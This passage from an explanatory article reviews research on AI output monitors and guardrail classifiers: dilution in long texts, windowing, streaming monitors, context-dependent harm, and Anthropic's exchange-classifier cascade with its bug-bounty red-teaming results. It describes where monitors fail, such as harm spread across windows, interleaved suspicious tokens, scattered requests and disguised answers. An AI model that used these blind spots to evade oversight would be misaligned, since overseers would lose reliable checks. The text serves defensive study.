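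A monitor that requires more evidence can also miss harm in short answers. If someone asks whether it is safe to double a dose of heart medicine, the single word "Yes" may be dangerous. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, point out that a rule requiring a long run of suspicious tokens cannot catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens, and that most benchmarks hide this fault because they contain few such answers. At each token, their monitor estimates the probability that the answer so far is harmful. It flags the answer if one probability reaches 0.975 or if two in a row reach 0.70.

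### Judging each window separately

Chen and colleagues' first remedy for guardrail models is to cut the text into separate windows of 64 to 512 words. The guardrail model judges each window independently and flags the whole text if any window is unsafe. The 60-word paragraph about cleaning products then makes up 23% of a 256-word window, however long the manual is. Each window also resembles the texts the model was trained on.

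The windows restored most of the lost performance. For texts of 32,768 words, windows of 256 words raised the average F1 for harmful texts across six guardrail models from 40% to 78%. On texts of 256 words, the original models did slightly better when the text was not divided further.

Chen and colleagues' windows do not overlap, so a boundary may cut through a harmful passage. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a monitor for prompts, uses overlapping windows. If 256-word windows start every 128 words, any passage of up to 128 words lies entirely inside at least one of them. But a text of 32,768 words needs 255 windows instead of 128. The paper recommends this method mainly for checks that can run after the prompt has gone through, since the extra windows take time to check.

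Separate windows also add false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless 256-word windows and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless text of 32,768 words, with 128 windows, is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁸ = 12%

To keep the false-positive rate for the whole text at 0.1%, the operator would need a classifier that wrongly flags only about one window in 128,000. Requiring two flagged windows would cut that rate from 12% to about 0.7%, but the monitor would then miss any harm that fits inside one window.

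In practice, errors within a document are correlated, so a toxicology textbook may trigger many false flags and a gardening book none. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false flags, which is 128 × 0.001 = 0.128 per text. It concentrates them in fewer texts:

share of harmless texts flagged = average flags per text / average flags in a flagged text

If a wrongly flagged text has four falsely flagged windows on average, the monitor flags 3.2% of harmless texts. If all the windows of a text always received the same verdict, it would flag only 0.1%. As the verdicts on a text's windows become more correlated, the monitor wrongly blocks fewer texts, but the remaining false alarms repeatedly affect the same people, such as toxicologists.

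Chen and colleagues measured how false alarms grew with 256-word windows:

| Length of text | Windows | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 1 | 14% |
| 1,024 words | 4 | 21% |
| 4,096 words | 16 | 28% |
| 16,384 words | 64 | 39% |
| 32,768 words | 128 | 45% |

*Averages over six guardrail models.*

If every window had an independent 14% chance of a false flag, the models would have flagged nearly all of the longest texts. They flagged fewer than half, partly because the benchmark passage in each text was more likely to cause a false flag than the filtered Wikipedia text around it. Ordinary documents are not filtered this way, so their extra windows might add more false flags than the Wikipedia windows did.

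Smaller windows caused even more false alarms. When Chen and colleagues divided the longest texts into 512 windows of 64 words, the models flagged 75% of the harmless ones.

### Sharpening attention

The second remedy keeps the text whole and sharpens the attention heads that most consistently favour harmful passages. In these heads, Chen and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature below 1 before applying softmax, which widens the gaps between them. In the earlier softmax example, a passage of 100 tokens had a logit advantage of 3 over 32,000 harmless tokens and received 6% of the attention. Halving the temperature doubles the advantage to 6, which changes the passage's share to:

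100 × exp(6) / (100 × exp(6) + 32,000) = 56%

Sharpening strengthens whatever weighting the head already applies, so the researchers don't need to know where the harmful passage is, unlike in their earlier experiment.

Lowering the temperature also amplifies attention to the wrong tokens. Suppose an alarming word in an innocent sentence has an advantage of 5 over the other harmless tokens. Halving the temperature raises its share of the attention from 0.4% to 23%, which leaves the harmful passage with 43% instead of the 56% it would receive if the word had no advantage. Choosing heads that reliably give more attention to harmful passages reduces this danger but does not remove it.

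Of the settings that Chen and colleagues tried, halving the temperature in 10% of the heads worked best for the longest texts. It raised the average F1 from 40% to 56%, a much smaller gain than with windows. Reducing the temperature to a tenth in the same heads gave only 49%. The method also requires access to the guardrail model's internal calculations, so an operator who rents a closed model cannot use it.

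### Choosing the settings by length

The best window size or temperature varies with the length of the text, so the third remedy is a table of settings. For each guardrail model and each of the other two remedies, Chen and colleagues tested the possible settings, including no change, on prompts and answers of eight lengths. They recorded the setting with the highest F1 in each of the 16 cases and then kept the table fixed.

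The guardrail model first judges a new text in the ordinary way. If it judges the text unsafe, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the system looks up the setting for texts of that length and type and judges the text again with windows or sharpened attention.

| Test | Original | With windows | With sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in Wikipedia text (F1) | 65% | 82% | 76% |
| Attack prompts with many harmful examples (recall) | 74% | 100% | 80% |
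| Harmful requests inside harmless text (recall) | 65% | 81% | 75% |
| Lengthened answers, first set (F1) | 52% | 78% | 71% |
| Lengthened answers, second set (F1) | 54% | 76% | 69% |

*Averages over six guardrail models, with settings chosen by length.*

Windows raised scores by an average of about 22 points over the five tests, and sharpened attention raised them by 13. Chen and colleagues fitted the tables only on part of the first test, so the gains on the other four suggest that the settings transfer to somewhat different texts. But both sets of lengthened answers also used Wikipedia as filler, and the two tests of attack prompts contained no harmless texts, so a monitor could score 100% on those two by flagging everything.

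Most of the gain from windows came from using a single fixed setting for each guardrail model, which raised the average by 20.4 points. Using the table to choose settings by length and type, and keeping the first unsafe verdict, added only 1.4 points. An operator could therefore start with one window size and get most of the benefit.

The gains varied greatly between guardrail models. Windows added about 40 points for each of two NemotronGuard models, which had done badly on long texts. PolyGuard and the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Gen were already fairly robust. Windows lowered PolyGuard's score by 0.1 points and raised Qwen3Guard-Gen's by 1.8, while sharpened attention raised them by 1.3 and 1.6 points respectively.

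Part of the 22-point average gain came from fixing unreadable verdicts. On the attack prompts with many harmful examples, the model YuFeng-XGuard gave unreadable output 88% of the time, and windows raised its recall from 11% to 100%. That improvement accounts for about 3 of the 22 points.

The remedies also have drawbacks. On the first test, false positives rose from 17% to 29% with windows and to 22% with sharpened attention. For the longest texts, the system with windows processed 2.9 times as many tokens as the original guardrail model, compared with 1.8 times for sharpened attention. Sharpened attention uses extra tokens because any text that passes the first check may need a second one.

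False positives sometimes fell on the lengthened answers, even though the system never overturns an unsafe verdict. This is probably because unreadable verdicts on harmless texts count as false positives, and the second check can replace them with readable "safe" verdicts.

### Harm that no window contains

A monitor that judges each window separately cannot detect harm that exists only in the combination of distant passages. Suppose three travel diaries each reveal a different woman's street, the colour of her front door and the hour of her morning run, with each detail in its own window. Swapping windows between the diaries could leave each with one woman's street, another's door colour and the third's running hour. No diary would then reveal all three details about the same woman, but the nine windows would be unchanged, so the monitor could not tell the two sets of diaries apart.

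If the monitor flags any of the original, dangerous diaries, it must have flagged at least one of the nine windows. That window is also in one of the mixed diaries, so the monitor must flag that diary too, which is a false alarm.

Adding up the scores doesn't help, because the swap doesn't change the nine windows' total score. The dangerous diaries therefore have the same average score as the mixed ones. A better classifier wouldn't change this, because no single window contains the information that distinguishes the two sets.

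*HaloGuard 1.0* claims that overlapping windows can catch a harmful request that someone has spread through a long prompt so that each region looks safe. The rule passes the whole prompt if every window looks safe, so this works only if some window contains enough of the request to look unsafe.

In Chen and colleagues' system, only the first check, which reads the whole text, could connect details in different windows. It is also the check that dilution weakens. If the three details total 60 words and are spread over 20,000 words, any window that holds all three is at least 99.7% other text. At that level of dilution, the guardrail models missed even most passages that were harmful by themselves.

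## What can a monitor tell before an answer is finished?

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. A monitor that checks only finished answers can delete a harmful one, but the user may already have read it. The operator could instead hold the answer back until the monitor has checked it, but at 40 tokens per second, the 3,000-word cleaning guide (about 4,000 tokens) would take 100 seconds to appear.

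A streaming monitor repeatedly scores the answer so far as the model generates it, and after each score the system either continues or stops. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that such monitors work without the rest of the answer, so they tend to block sensitive but harmless answers and miss some harmful ones. For example, "Some people pour both cleaners into one bucket" could begin a warning or a recommendation, and the monitor may have to decide before the next sentence shows which.

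*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds each piece of an answer in a small buffer until the monitor has checked it. In a simulation, the average answer had 16 pieces of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds per answer. Checking each piece while the model wrote the next added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because writing ten tokens took longer than checking them.

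Unfinished text is harder to judge than finished text, and a monitor that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers when it read them whole. When it judged the same answers as they grew, it flagged 37%, even though an answer counted as flagged only after ten alarms.

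### Why the final label misleads

Most training data has only one label per answer, so the simplest way to train a streaming monitor is to give that label to every prefix (the answer up to a given token). Cunningham and colleagues explain why this is a problem. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, the monitor is trained on the same opening once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless".

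Suppose a share *q* of the answers with this opening turn harmful, and the monitor gives the opening a probability *p* of being harmful. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, averages:

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* = *q*, which is 50% for the two answers. The monitor therefore learns to forecast how such answers usually end. The forecast may be accurate even though all the text so far is harmless.

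The user's question is often the best clue to how an answer will end, so a monitor may learn to judge the question and ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues found this in their own monitor. Their first training set marked where the harm began, but 97.8% of its 144,721 harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the marks added almost nothing to the final label.

The monitor was tested on 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which turned harmful partway through while the other stayed harmless. It flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless answer, though a monitor that based its flags on the answers and made mistakes would be expected to do so occasionally. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

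### Labelling individual words

Li and colleagues tried to solve the labelling problem by labelling individual words. They had a language model mark each sentence of an answer as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, they labelled the words that carry most of the meaning, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful. In "Pour both cleaners into the bucket", "pour", "cleaners" and "bucket" would count as harmful but "into" would not. Their dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers.

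Their monitor learns from these word labels and from the label of the whole answer. A third part of the loss discourages it from calling an answer harmful without finding a harmful token in it. If *h* is the probability that the whole answer is harmful and *m* is the highest probability for any token, the penalty is:

penalty = −log(1 − *h* + *h* × *m*)

When *h* is 0.9, the penalty is 1.66 if *m* is 0.1 but only 0.09 if *m* is 0.9. Leaving this part out lowered macro-F1 by 1 to 5 points, depending on model size.

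In use, the monitor stops an answer once it has flagged *k* tokens as harmful. As the researchers raised *k*, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. With *k* set to 4, macro-F1 was between 95.6% and 97.9% for the three model sizes, about the same as when whole answers were read. The monitor read an average of 18% of a harmful answer before stopping it.

The test was probably easier than real use. Li and colleagues kept a harmless answer only if the language model had marked every sentence in it as harmless. Between collection and the final dataset, they lost 45% of the harmless answers but only 9% of the harmful ones. Many of the discarded harmless answers presumably contained a sentence that looked harmful, which is the kind of answer that causes false alarms. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on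 three other sets of answers, where its F1 for harmful answers averaged 74.5%, compared with 97.2% on FineHarm.

### Marking where the harm begins

Another approach marks only the onset, the point at which an answer becomes harmful. It labels every token before the onset "harmless" and every later token "harmful". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how to find the onset automatically. Several language models write continuations for each prefix of a harmful answer. If a guardrail model flags at least 85% of the resulting answers, another language model judges the prefix alone. The onset is the first token at which both checks find harm. The second check is necessary because language models may continue even a harmless opening in a harmful way.

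*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) used the smallest streaming monitor from that report as a teacher for a new monitor, which shares most of its calculations with the model it monitors. The teacher found an onset in 88.4% of the harmful training answers. The researchers then labelled 128 random positions in each answer as before or after the onset. If the teacher found no onset, they labelled the random positions harmless and only the final token harmful.

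They tested the monitor on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless answers, it caught 83.6% of the harmful ones, typically five tokens after the harm began. With a threshold meant to flag 1%, it caught 59.5%. On a separate set of harmless answers, the two thresholds flagged 8.3% and 1.8%. Even 1% is far above the 0.1% of harmless answers that Cunningham and colleagues allowed several of their classifiers to flag, and a threshold that strict would catch even fewer harmful answers.

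Labels inside the answer made a large difference. A version trained only on labels at the end of each answer caught 19.9% of the harmful answers at the 5% setting, compared with 83.5% for the version with 128 labelled positions. Both had an F1 of about 81.5% on complete answers, so testing only finished text would not have revealed this difference. The teacher's marks seem to matter mainly for speed. In a small pilot without them, the monitor caught 85.0% of harmful answers, but its typical delay was 25 tokens instead of five.

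Zibakhsh and colleagues replayed stored answers, as most researchers do. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that scored new answers while a model wrote them. This test is closer to real use, but nobody has labelled new answers in advance, so the reference labels are less certain.

### Letting the loss find the harmful part

Cunningham and colleagues kept the single label per exchange and changed how much each token counts in training. Let *z*ₜ be the probe's score at token *t*, smoothed over neighbouring tokens, and let *L*ₜ be the cross-entropy between that score and the final label. The loss for the exchange is a weighted sum:

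loss = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*L*ₙ

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / (exp(*z*₁/τ) + … + exp(*z*ₙ/τ))

The weights come from the softmax function, so the tokens with the highest scores count most. The researchers set the temperature τ to 1.

Suppose a probe gives four points in an answer the scores −3, −3, −3 and +3:

| Final label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.30 | 0.07 |
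| Harmless | 0.80 | 3.03 |

*Calculated with a temperature of 1.*

If the answer is harmful, equal weights penalise the probe for the three low scores, even though the text at those points may be harmless. Softmax weights nearly ignore the low scores, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and still classify the whole answer correctly. If the answer is harmless, the high score is a false alarm, and softmax weights make it account for nearly all of the loss. This suits a streaming monitor, because one false alarm is enough to stop a good answer.

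This method doesn't need labels marking where the harm begins, but it also gives the probe no other information about where the harm is. If most harmful answers in the training data opened with the same eager agreement, the probe could learn to give that opening a high score, and the weighting would not correct the error.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past the safeguards. The weighting and the smoothing each helped on their own, and the probe did best with both, when about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. But the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the harmful text had appeared, so we can learn little from this result about how early the probe reacts.

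### Averaging over 16 tokens

The smoothed score is the mean of the probe's logits for the latest 16 tokens. Suppose that ordinary tokens score −2, suspicious ones score +10, and the monitor flags any average above zero:

| Suspicious tokens among the latest 16 | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | Pass |
| 2 | −0.50 | Pass |
| 3 | +0.25 | Flag |
| 6 | +2.50 | Flag |

Like the rolling means described earlier, this keeps one stray word from stopping the answer. But the monitor also misses harm that occupies only one or two tokens, and it reacts more slowly to weak evidence. After a harmless stretch, a passage whose tokens score +10 triggers a flag at its third token. If they score only +2, the flag comes at the ninth.

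Averaging can also miss harm interleaved with harmless text. If every eighth token scores +10 and the rest score −2, any 16 neighbouring tokens average −0.5. An 800-token answer could therefore contain 100 suspicious tokens and still pass. Real harmful sentences are less likely to produce such a regular pattern, because the activations at each token also reflect the words before it.

The rule used by Li and colleagues would stop that answer at the fourth suspicious token, because it counts suspicious tokens over the whole answer. But this also makes it more likely to stop a long harmless answer by mistake. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a harmless 400-token answer has a 0.08% chance of reaching four false alarms, and a 4,000-token answer has a 57% chance.

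In live use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average, in which older scores gradually lose influence. The monitor then stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

### Do early stops depend on early harm?

A monitor is right to stop an answer early only if the answer is already harmful by that point. If a cleaning guide has a dangerous paragraph halfway through, even a perfect monitor must read half the guide before stopping it. Most tests would count a monitor that stopped after 18% as correct because the guide as a whole is harmful, even though the text up to that point was harmless.

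In FineHarm, harm usually starts early. The typical harmful answer has about 21 sentences, and 46% of the sentences in these answers are harmful. If the harmful sentences fell at random, the first would come around the second sentence, about a tenth of the way through. Li and colleagues report that their monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of the tokens. They add that harmful words are spread roughly evenly over the answers, so a model can't just memorise their position. But how early a monitor can stop an answer depends on where the first harmful word appears, and harmful words are also spread evenly in an answer that is harmful from beginning to end.

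Yu and colleagues report that their monitor caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences, averaged over five sets. They counted from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm began, so a flag raised before any harm appeared would also count as a success. On StreamSafe, a set that includes the model's reasoning before its answer, the monitor caught 55% of harmful cases by the first sentence, compared with 83% on a set of ordinary answers. It had caught 99.8% by the sixth sentence, so even this set is little help in judging how the monitor handles harm that appears several pages in.

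To check the timing, Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers and compared those positions with the points where monitors intervened. Li and colleagues' monitor and the largest streaming Qwen3Guard model both tended to stop answers before the harm began. Fang and colleagues' own method, which detects selected patterns in a guardrail model's activations, matched the human marks more closely. However, they compared overall distributions, which can match even if a monitor stops many individual answers at the wrong point.

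Lenin and colleagues' pairs are the clearest test of harm that starts late. To raise the share of correct pairs above 13.9%, the researchers wrote new training answers. About half of the harmful ones began harmlessly, and the researchers generated the opening and the continuation separately so they knew exactly where the harm began. An early attempt raised the share of correct pairs to 88% but improved F1 on six ordinary benchmarks by only 0.16 points. In that attempt, different language models had written the harmless and harmful answers, and the monitor had probably learned to recognise their styles.

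For the later version, the same model wrote both answers in each pair. The researchers then averaged the parameters of the original monitor and the retrained one. In one round of these experiments, the retrained monitor had an onset recall of 72.6%, compared with 47.6% for the average. But the average scored higher on the ordinary benchmarks, with a macro-F1 of 81.0% compared with 76.3%. A developer choosing between the two by benchmark scores would have picked the average, which was worse at catching harm that starts late. Lenin and colleagues released an averaged model.

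Even this test provides little evidence about long documents. Lenin and colleagues trained their monitor on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, the monitor scores one window at the start and another at the end, about 4,000 tokens in total. It would miss a dangerous paragraph in the middle of a 30,000-word manual, and it cannot place the second window until the answer is finished.

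## How can an answer be harmful only in combination with something else?

A monitor could misjudge some answers even if it weighed every word perfectly. The earlier reply "Yes, you can safely double it" may be about vanilla or a heart medicine, and the evidence is outside the text rather than buried in it, as it is with dilution. Social networks already faced this problem with memes, where a caption may be harmful only in combination with its picture.

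### A caption that changes with its picture

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built a set of 10,000 memes to test whether classifiers combine the picture and the caption. In their mild example, the caption "love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk. The same skunk picture is harmless if the caption only says that skunks have a particular smell. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives a harsher example, in which a caption about a "blast" is innocent over friends dancing at a party but becomes a racist joke about explosions over a man in traditional dress.

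For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a replacement picture or caption that would make it harmless with as little change as possible. The researchers call these harmless versions benign confounders. They also discarded memes containing slurs, which a classifier could recognise from the text alone. Half of the memes in the test set are hateful, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

A monitor can't solve this task by scoring the caption and the picture separately and adding the scores, for the same reason that a monitor judging separate windows couldn't tell the swapped travel diaries apart. The same researchers give a second example, "look how many people love you" over a lone tumbleweed. Swapping the skunk and the tumbleweed mostly removes both jokes, but the total score for the two examples stays the same because they still contain the same captions and pictures.

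The results fit this argument. Averaging the scores of a text model and an image model was barely more accurate than using the text model alone, while models that processed both parts together did better. Five years later, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, came close to human accuracy by training a 7-billion-parameter model on this dataset:

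| Who or what judged the memes | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image model alone | 2020 | 53% |
| Text model alone | 2020 | 63% |
| Average of the two scores | 2020 | 63% |
| Best model using both parts together | 2020 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, without training on the dataset | 2025 | 65% |
| Best model trained on the dataset | 2025 | 82% |
| Trained human annotators | 2020 | 85% |

*Results of Kiela and colleagues and Mei and colleagues.*

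The remaining gap of about three points may mean little, because separate batches of human judgements ranged from 83% to 87%. The skill also transfers poorly, which is a larger worry. Another model reached 81% after Mei and colleagues trained it on these memes, but only 65% when they trained it on memes about COVID-19 instead. New memes keep referring to new events, so a platform's classifier often has to judge memes about topics that weren't in its training data.

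*ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models usually did worse when they had to explain how the caption and picture fit together before giving a verdict. The macro-F1 of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 72% to 62%. A larger model reached 81%, one point above the previous best system, after training that taught it the moderation rules and then rewarded explanations leading to confident, correct verdicts. The researchers left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company's servers blocked over 30% of the requests as harmful, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest models.

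### When the previous comment changes the verdict

The meaning of text can depend on other text in the same way. "Great argument!" is praise after a good argument and mockery after a bad one. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) tested how often this matters. Two groups of people judged the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title.

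The verdict differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were judged toxic only with context, and four only without it. With so few changes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. Each group gave only three judgements per comment, so some verdicts would have differed even if both groups had seen the same thing. The nine-to-four split is weak evidence that context tends to raise toxicity, since 13 coin tosses give nine or more heads about 13% of the time. A larger comparison, in which people judged 10,000 comments with context and 10,000 others without it, gives stronger evidence. They called 1.5% of the first group toxic and 0.6% of the second.

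The researchers then trained classifiers with and without access to the previous comment, and found no significant benefit from context. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google, had an AUROC of 79% on the comments alone and 82% with the previous comment included. BERT, a language model the researchers trained on the new data, did slightly worse with context. But each test set had about 2,000 comments, of which only about 30 were toxic, and perhaps a few of those depended on context. A classifier could have judged all of those few correctly without visibly raising its average score. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) also points out that such classifiers used context in simple ways, generally by joining the two texts.

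*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by much of the same team, supports the first explanation. The team took 10,000 news comments that people had already judged without context and had other people judge them with the preceding post. The yes-or-no verdict changed for 5.3% of comments, about as often as on Wikipedia. This time, context usually made comments look less toxic. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its own, but it was a reply to someone who had asked for the title of a film.

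Giving Perspective the preceding post clearly reduced its errors on comments where the two groups' shares of toxic votes differed by at least 20 percentage points. The average over all comments didn't show this benefit, because thousands of them didn't need context. An average score can hide the value of context, much as a benchmark of short texts hides the effect of dilution.

Xenos and colleagues also trained a model to predict from a comment alone whether context would change its toxicity score. The model's AUROC was about 80%. A platform could use such a model to decide which comments to reread with the earlier post, instead of rereading all of them.

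### Harmless pictures with harmless text

Models have done badly on tests made up of context-dependent cases, though such cases may be rare among ordinary comments. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) describe 8,187 pairs of a real picture and a written message to a chatbot. Three experts rated each picture, each message and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. In one pair, the picture shows a rooftop and the user writes about having always wondered what falling feels like. Each part is harmless on its own, but together they suggest that someone may be about to jump.

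The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were right about 90% of the time when the picture, the text and their combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% of the time when a safe picture and safe text became unsafe together. Random guessing among the three labels would be right 33% of the time. In 34% of the errors on combined pairs, the model had judged the picture and the text correctly by themselves, so recognizing either one better would not have prevented those errors.

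Models also made the opposite mistake of judging a harmless combination, such as a historical photograph with an educational question, to be harmful because one part looked alarming. Changing the instructions reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. When Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 to be helpful rather than harmless, its refusal rate fell from 62% to 10% on borderline requests, but also from 91% to 54% on unsafe ones.

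In a simpler test with two labels, the best model had an F1 of 75%, compared with 91% for people. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared each expert with a majority verdict that included the expert's own vote. Newer models have since appeared. Still, *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness, in which models judge safety from cues in the picture or the text alone rather than from their combined meaning.

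These tests concern what users send. An output monitor has an advantage when the model itself combines the parts. *UniSAFE* (2026) includes tasks in which a model merges several harmless pictures into a harmful one. A filter that checks the uploaded pictures one at a time may find nothing wrong, but an output monitor can check the finished picture. The monitor does not have this advantage when an answer is harmful only in combination with the question.

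### Why the answer alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose 1,000 conversations contain the reply "Yes, you can safely double it", and that 990 of them are about vanilla and 10 are about a heart medicine. An output-only classifier receives the same words every time, so it either blocks all 1,000 replies, including the 990 good ones, or lets the 10 dangerous ones through.

Blocking the reply only some of the time doesn't help. If the classifier blocks these words with probability *r*, it does so equally often in both kinds of conversation, so for this reply:

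recall = false-positive rate = *r*

This is no better than flagging conversations at random. More training data or a larger model can change *r*, but the two rates will stay equal until the classifier's input includes something that differs between the conversations.

Most answers make their subject clear. A page of advice about a medicine usually names the medicine, so the problem mainly affects short replies and answers that make sense only with the prompt.

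Reading only the prompt isn't enough either, because a model may answer a dangerous question safely. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), classifiers given only the prompt had a precision of 46% to 49%, so more than half of the exchanges they would have blocked were safe. Those classifiers were trained on prompts together with answers, and ones trained on prompts alone might do better. But if a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes complies, no classifier can reliably predict from the prompt alone which it will do.

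Many guardrail models, including the five that She and colleagues tested, receive both the question and the answer but have to judge only the answer. The extra text can mislead them, as documents added to the questions sometimes did in those tests.

### What the exchange classifier changed

Anthropic combined the two parts because its earlier safeguard, which used one classifier for prompts and a smaller one for answers, had two weaknesses. The prompt classifier overlooked the scattered requests mentioned earlier. Cunningham and colleagues also report that attackers could get answers whose harmful meaning couldn't be understood without the prompt, which the answer classifier never saw.

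The exchange classifier first checks the prompt, then rechecks the conversation as the answer grows. This can help with both weaknesses, because a scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to assemble it in its answer, and a disguised answer is easier to interpret alongside the prompt that set up the disguise. The researchers didn't need a special training method because their existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

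To compare the systems, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and the answers were at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts against the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, from 18.7 to 8.8 per million attempts, but the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing.

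Two events are very few from which to estimate a rate. If the expected number of serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts is μ, and they turn up independently, the chance of finding exactly *k* follows the Poisson distribution:

probability of *k* = exp(−μ) × μᵏ / *k*!

The 95% interval for μ is 0.24 to 7.2, or about 1 to 32 discoveries per million attempts. If μ were lower, the chance of two or more discoveries would be below 2.5%, and if it were higher, the chance of two or fewer would be below 2.5%. The interval for the earlier system is 10 to 32 per million. If the two systems were equally robust, two or fewer of the 15 discoveries would still involve the exchange classifier about 25% of the time.

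Even this calculation probably overstates the certainty, because attackers build on their earlier attempts and so their discoveries are not independent. The time attackers needed is some further evidence in favor of the new system. They found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the earlier system, after 27 hours on average, but only one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. However, this comparison also depends on a single discovery.

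The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the earlier tests and Claude Opus 4 in the later ones. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because robustness depended mainly on the classifiers in previous work. The difference in classifier size is harder to dismiss. The exchange classifier was larger than the earlier answer classifier, which is why it used more compute, and some of the improvement may have come from its size and not from seeing the prompt. Testing both kinds of input with classifiers of the same size would have separated the two effects.

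In live use, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of traffic, compared with 0.073% for the earlier system, so it did not achieve its result by refusing more.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the larger classifier on all of them wastes computing. Anthropic therefore turned to the two-stage screening described earlier, known as a cascade. Its average cost is:

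cost per exchange = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check

In the first version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of exchanges. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. In the final version, a probe that needed almost no extra compute escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, which lowers the average to about 0.055 units. The researchers also report that this is about an eighth of the first version's average.

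A probe suits this job for another reason. The model whose activations it reads has already read the prompt, so the probe gets the context without having to process the conversation again. Its training relied on the smoothing and weighted loss described earlier. For escalated exchanges, the system mixes the logits of both classifiers:

final score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × second classifier's logit

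Combining the probe with the second classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. But the second classifier never checks exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate, so the probe's threshold has to be low. On real traffic, the probe escalated about 110 exchanges for each one the system would have refused.

Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the final system, after some 1,700 hours of combined work:

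| System | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Per million attempts (95% interval) | Computing | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 (10–32) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 8.8 (1–32) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 (3–21) | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

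*Results of Cunningham and colleagues, with intervals calculated from the Poisson distribution.*

The intervals are too wide to rank the three newer systems, but together they had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no more robust than the earlier system, there would be only about a 4.5% chance of finding 8 or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities in them. This is better evidence for reading prompts and answers together than the first comparison alone, though newer and stronger classifiers may explain part of the difference.

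Anthropic also changed the tests for the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave attackers sample questions with the marking scheme, which should have made their work easier. The counts also leave out attacks from outside the reward programme. Expert attackers found methods that worked on all the questions against the cascade of two exchange classifiers, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

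The saving in computing is much more certain than the gain in robustness. The final system used less than a twenty-eighth of the computing that the earlier one did, and the results show no sign that it was easier to defeat.

### Does disguise spoil the answer?

Disguised answers might need no special defence if the disguise makes them useless. A model that has to follow a complicated disguise while solving a difficult problem may get the problem wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, but only 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another.

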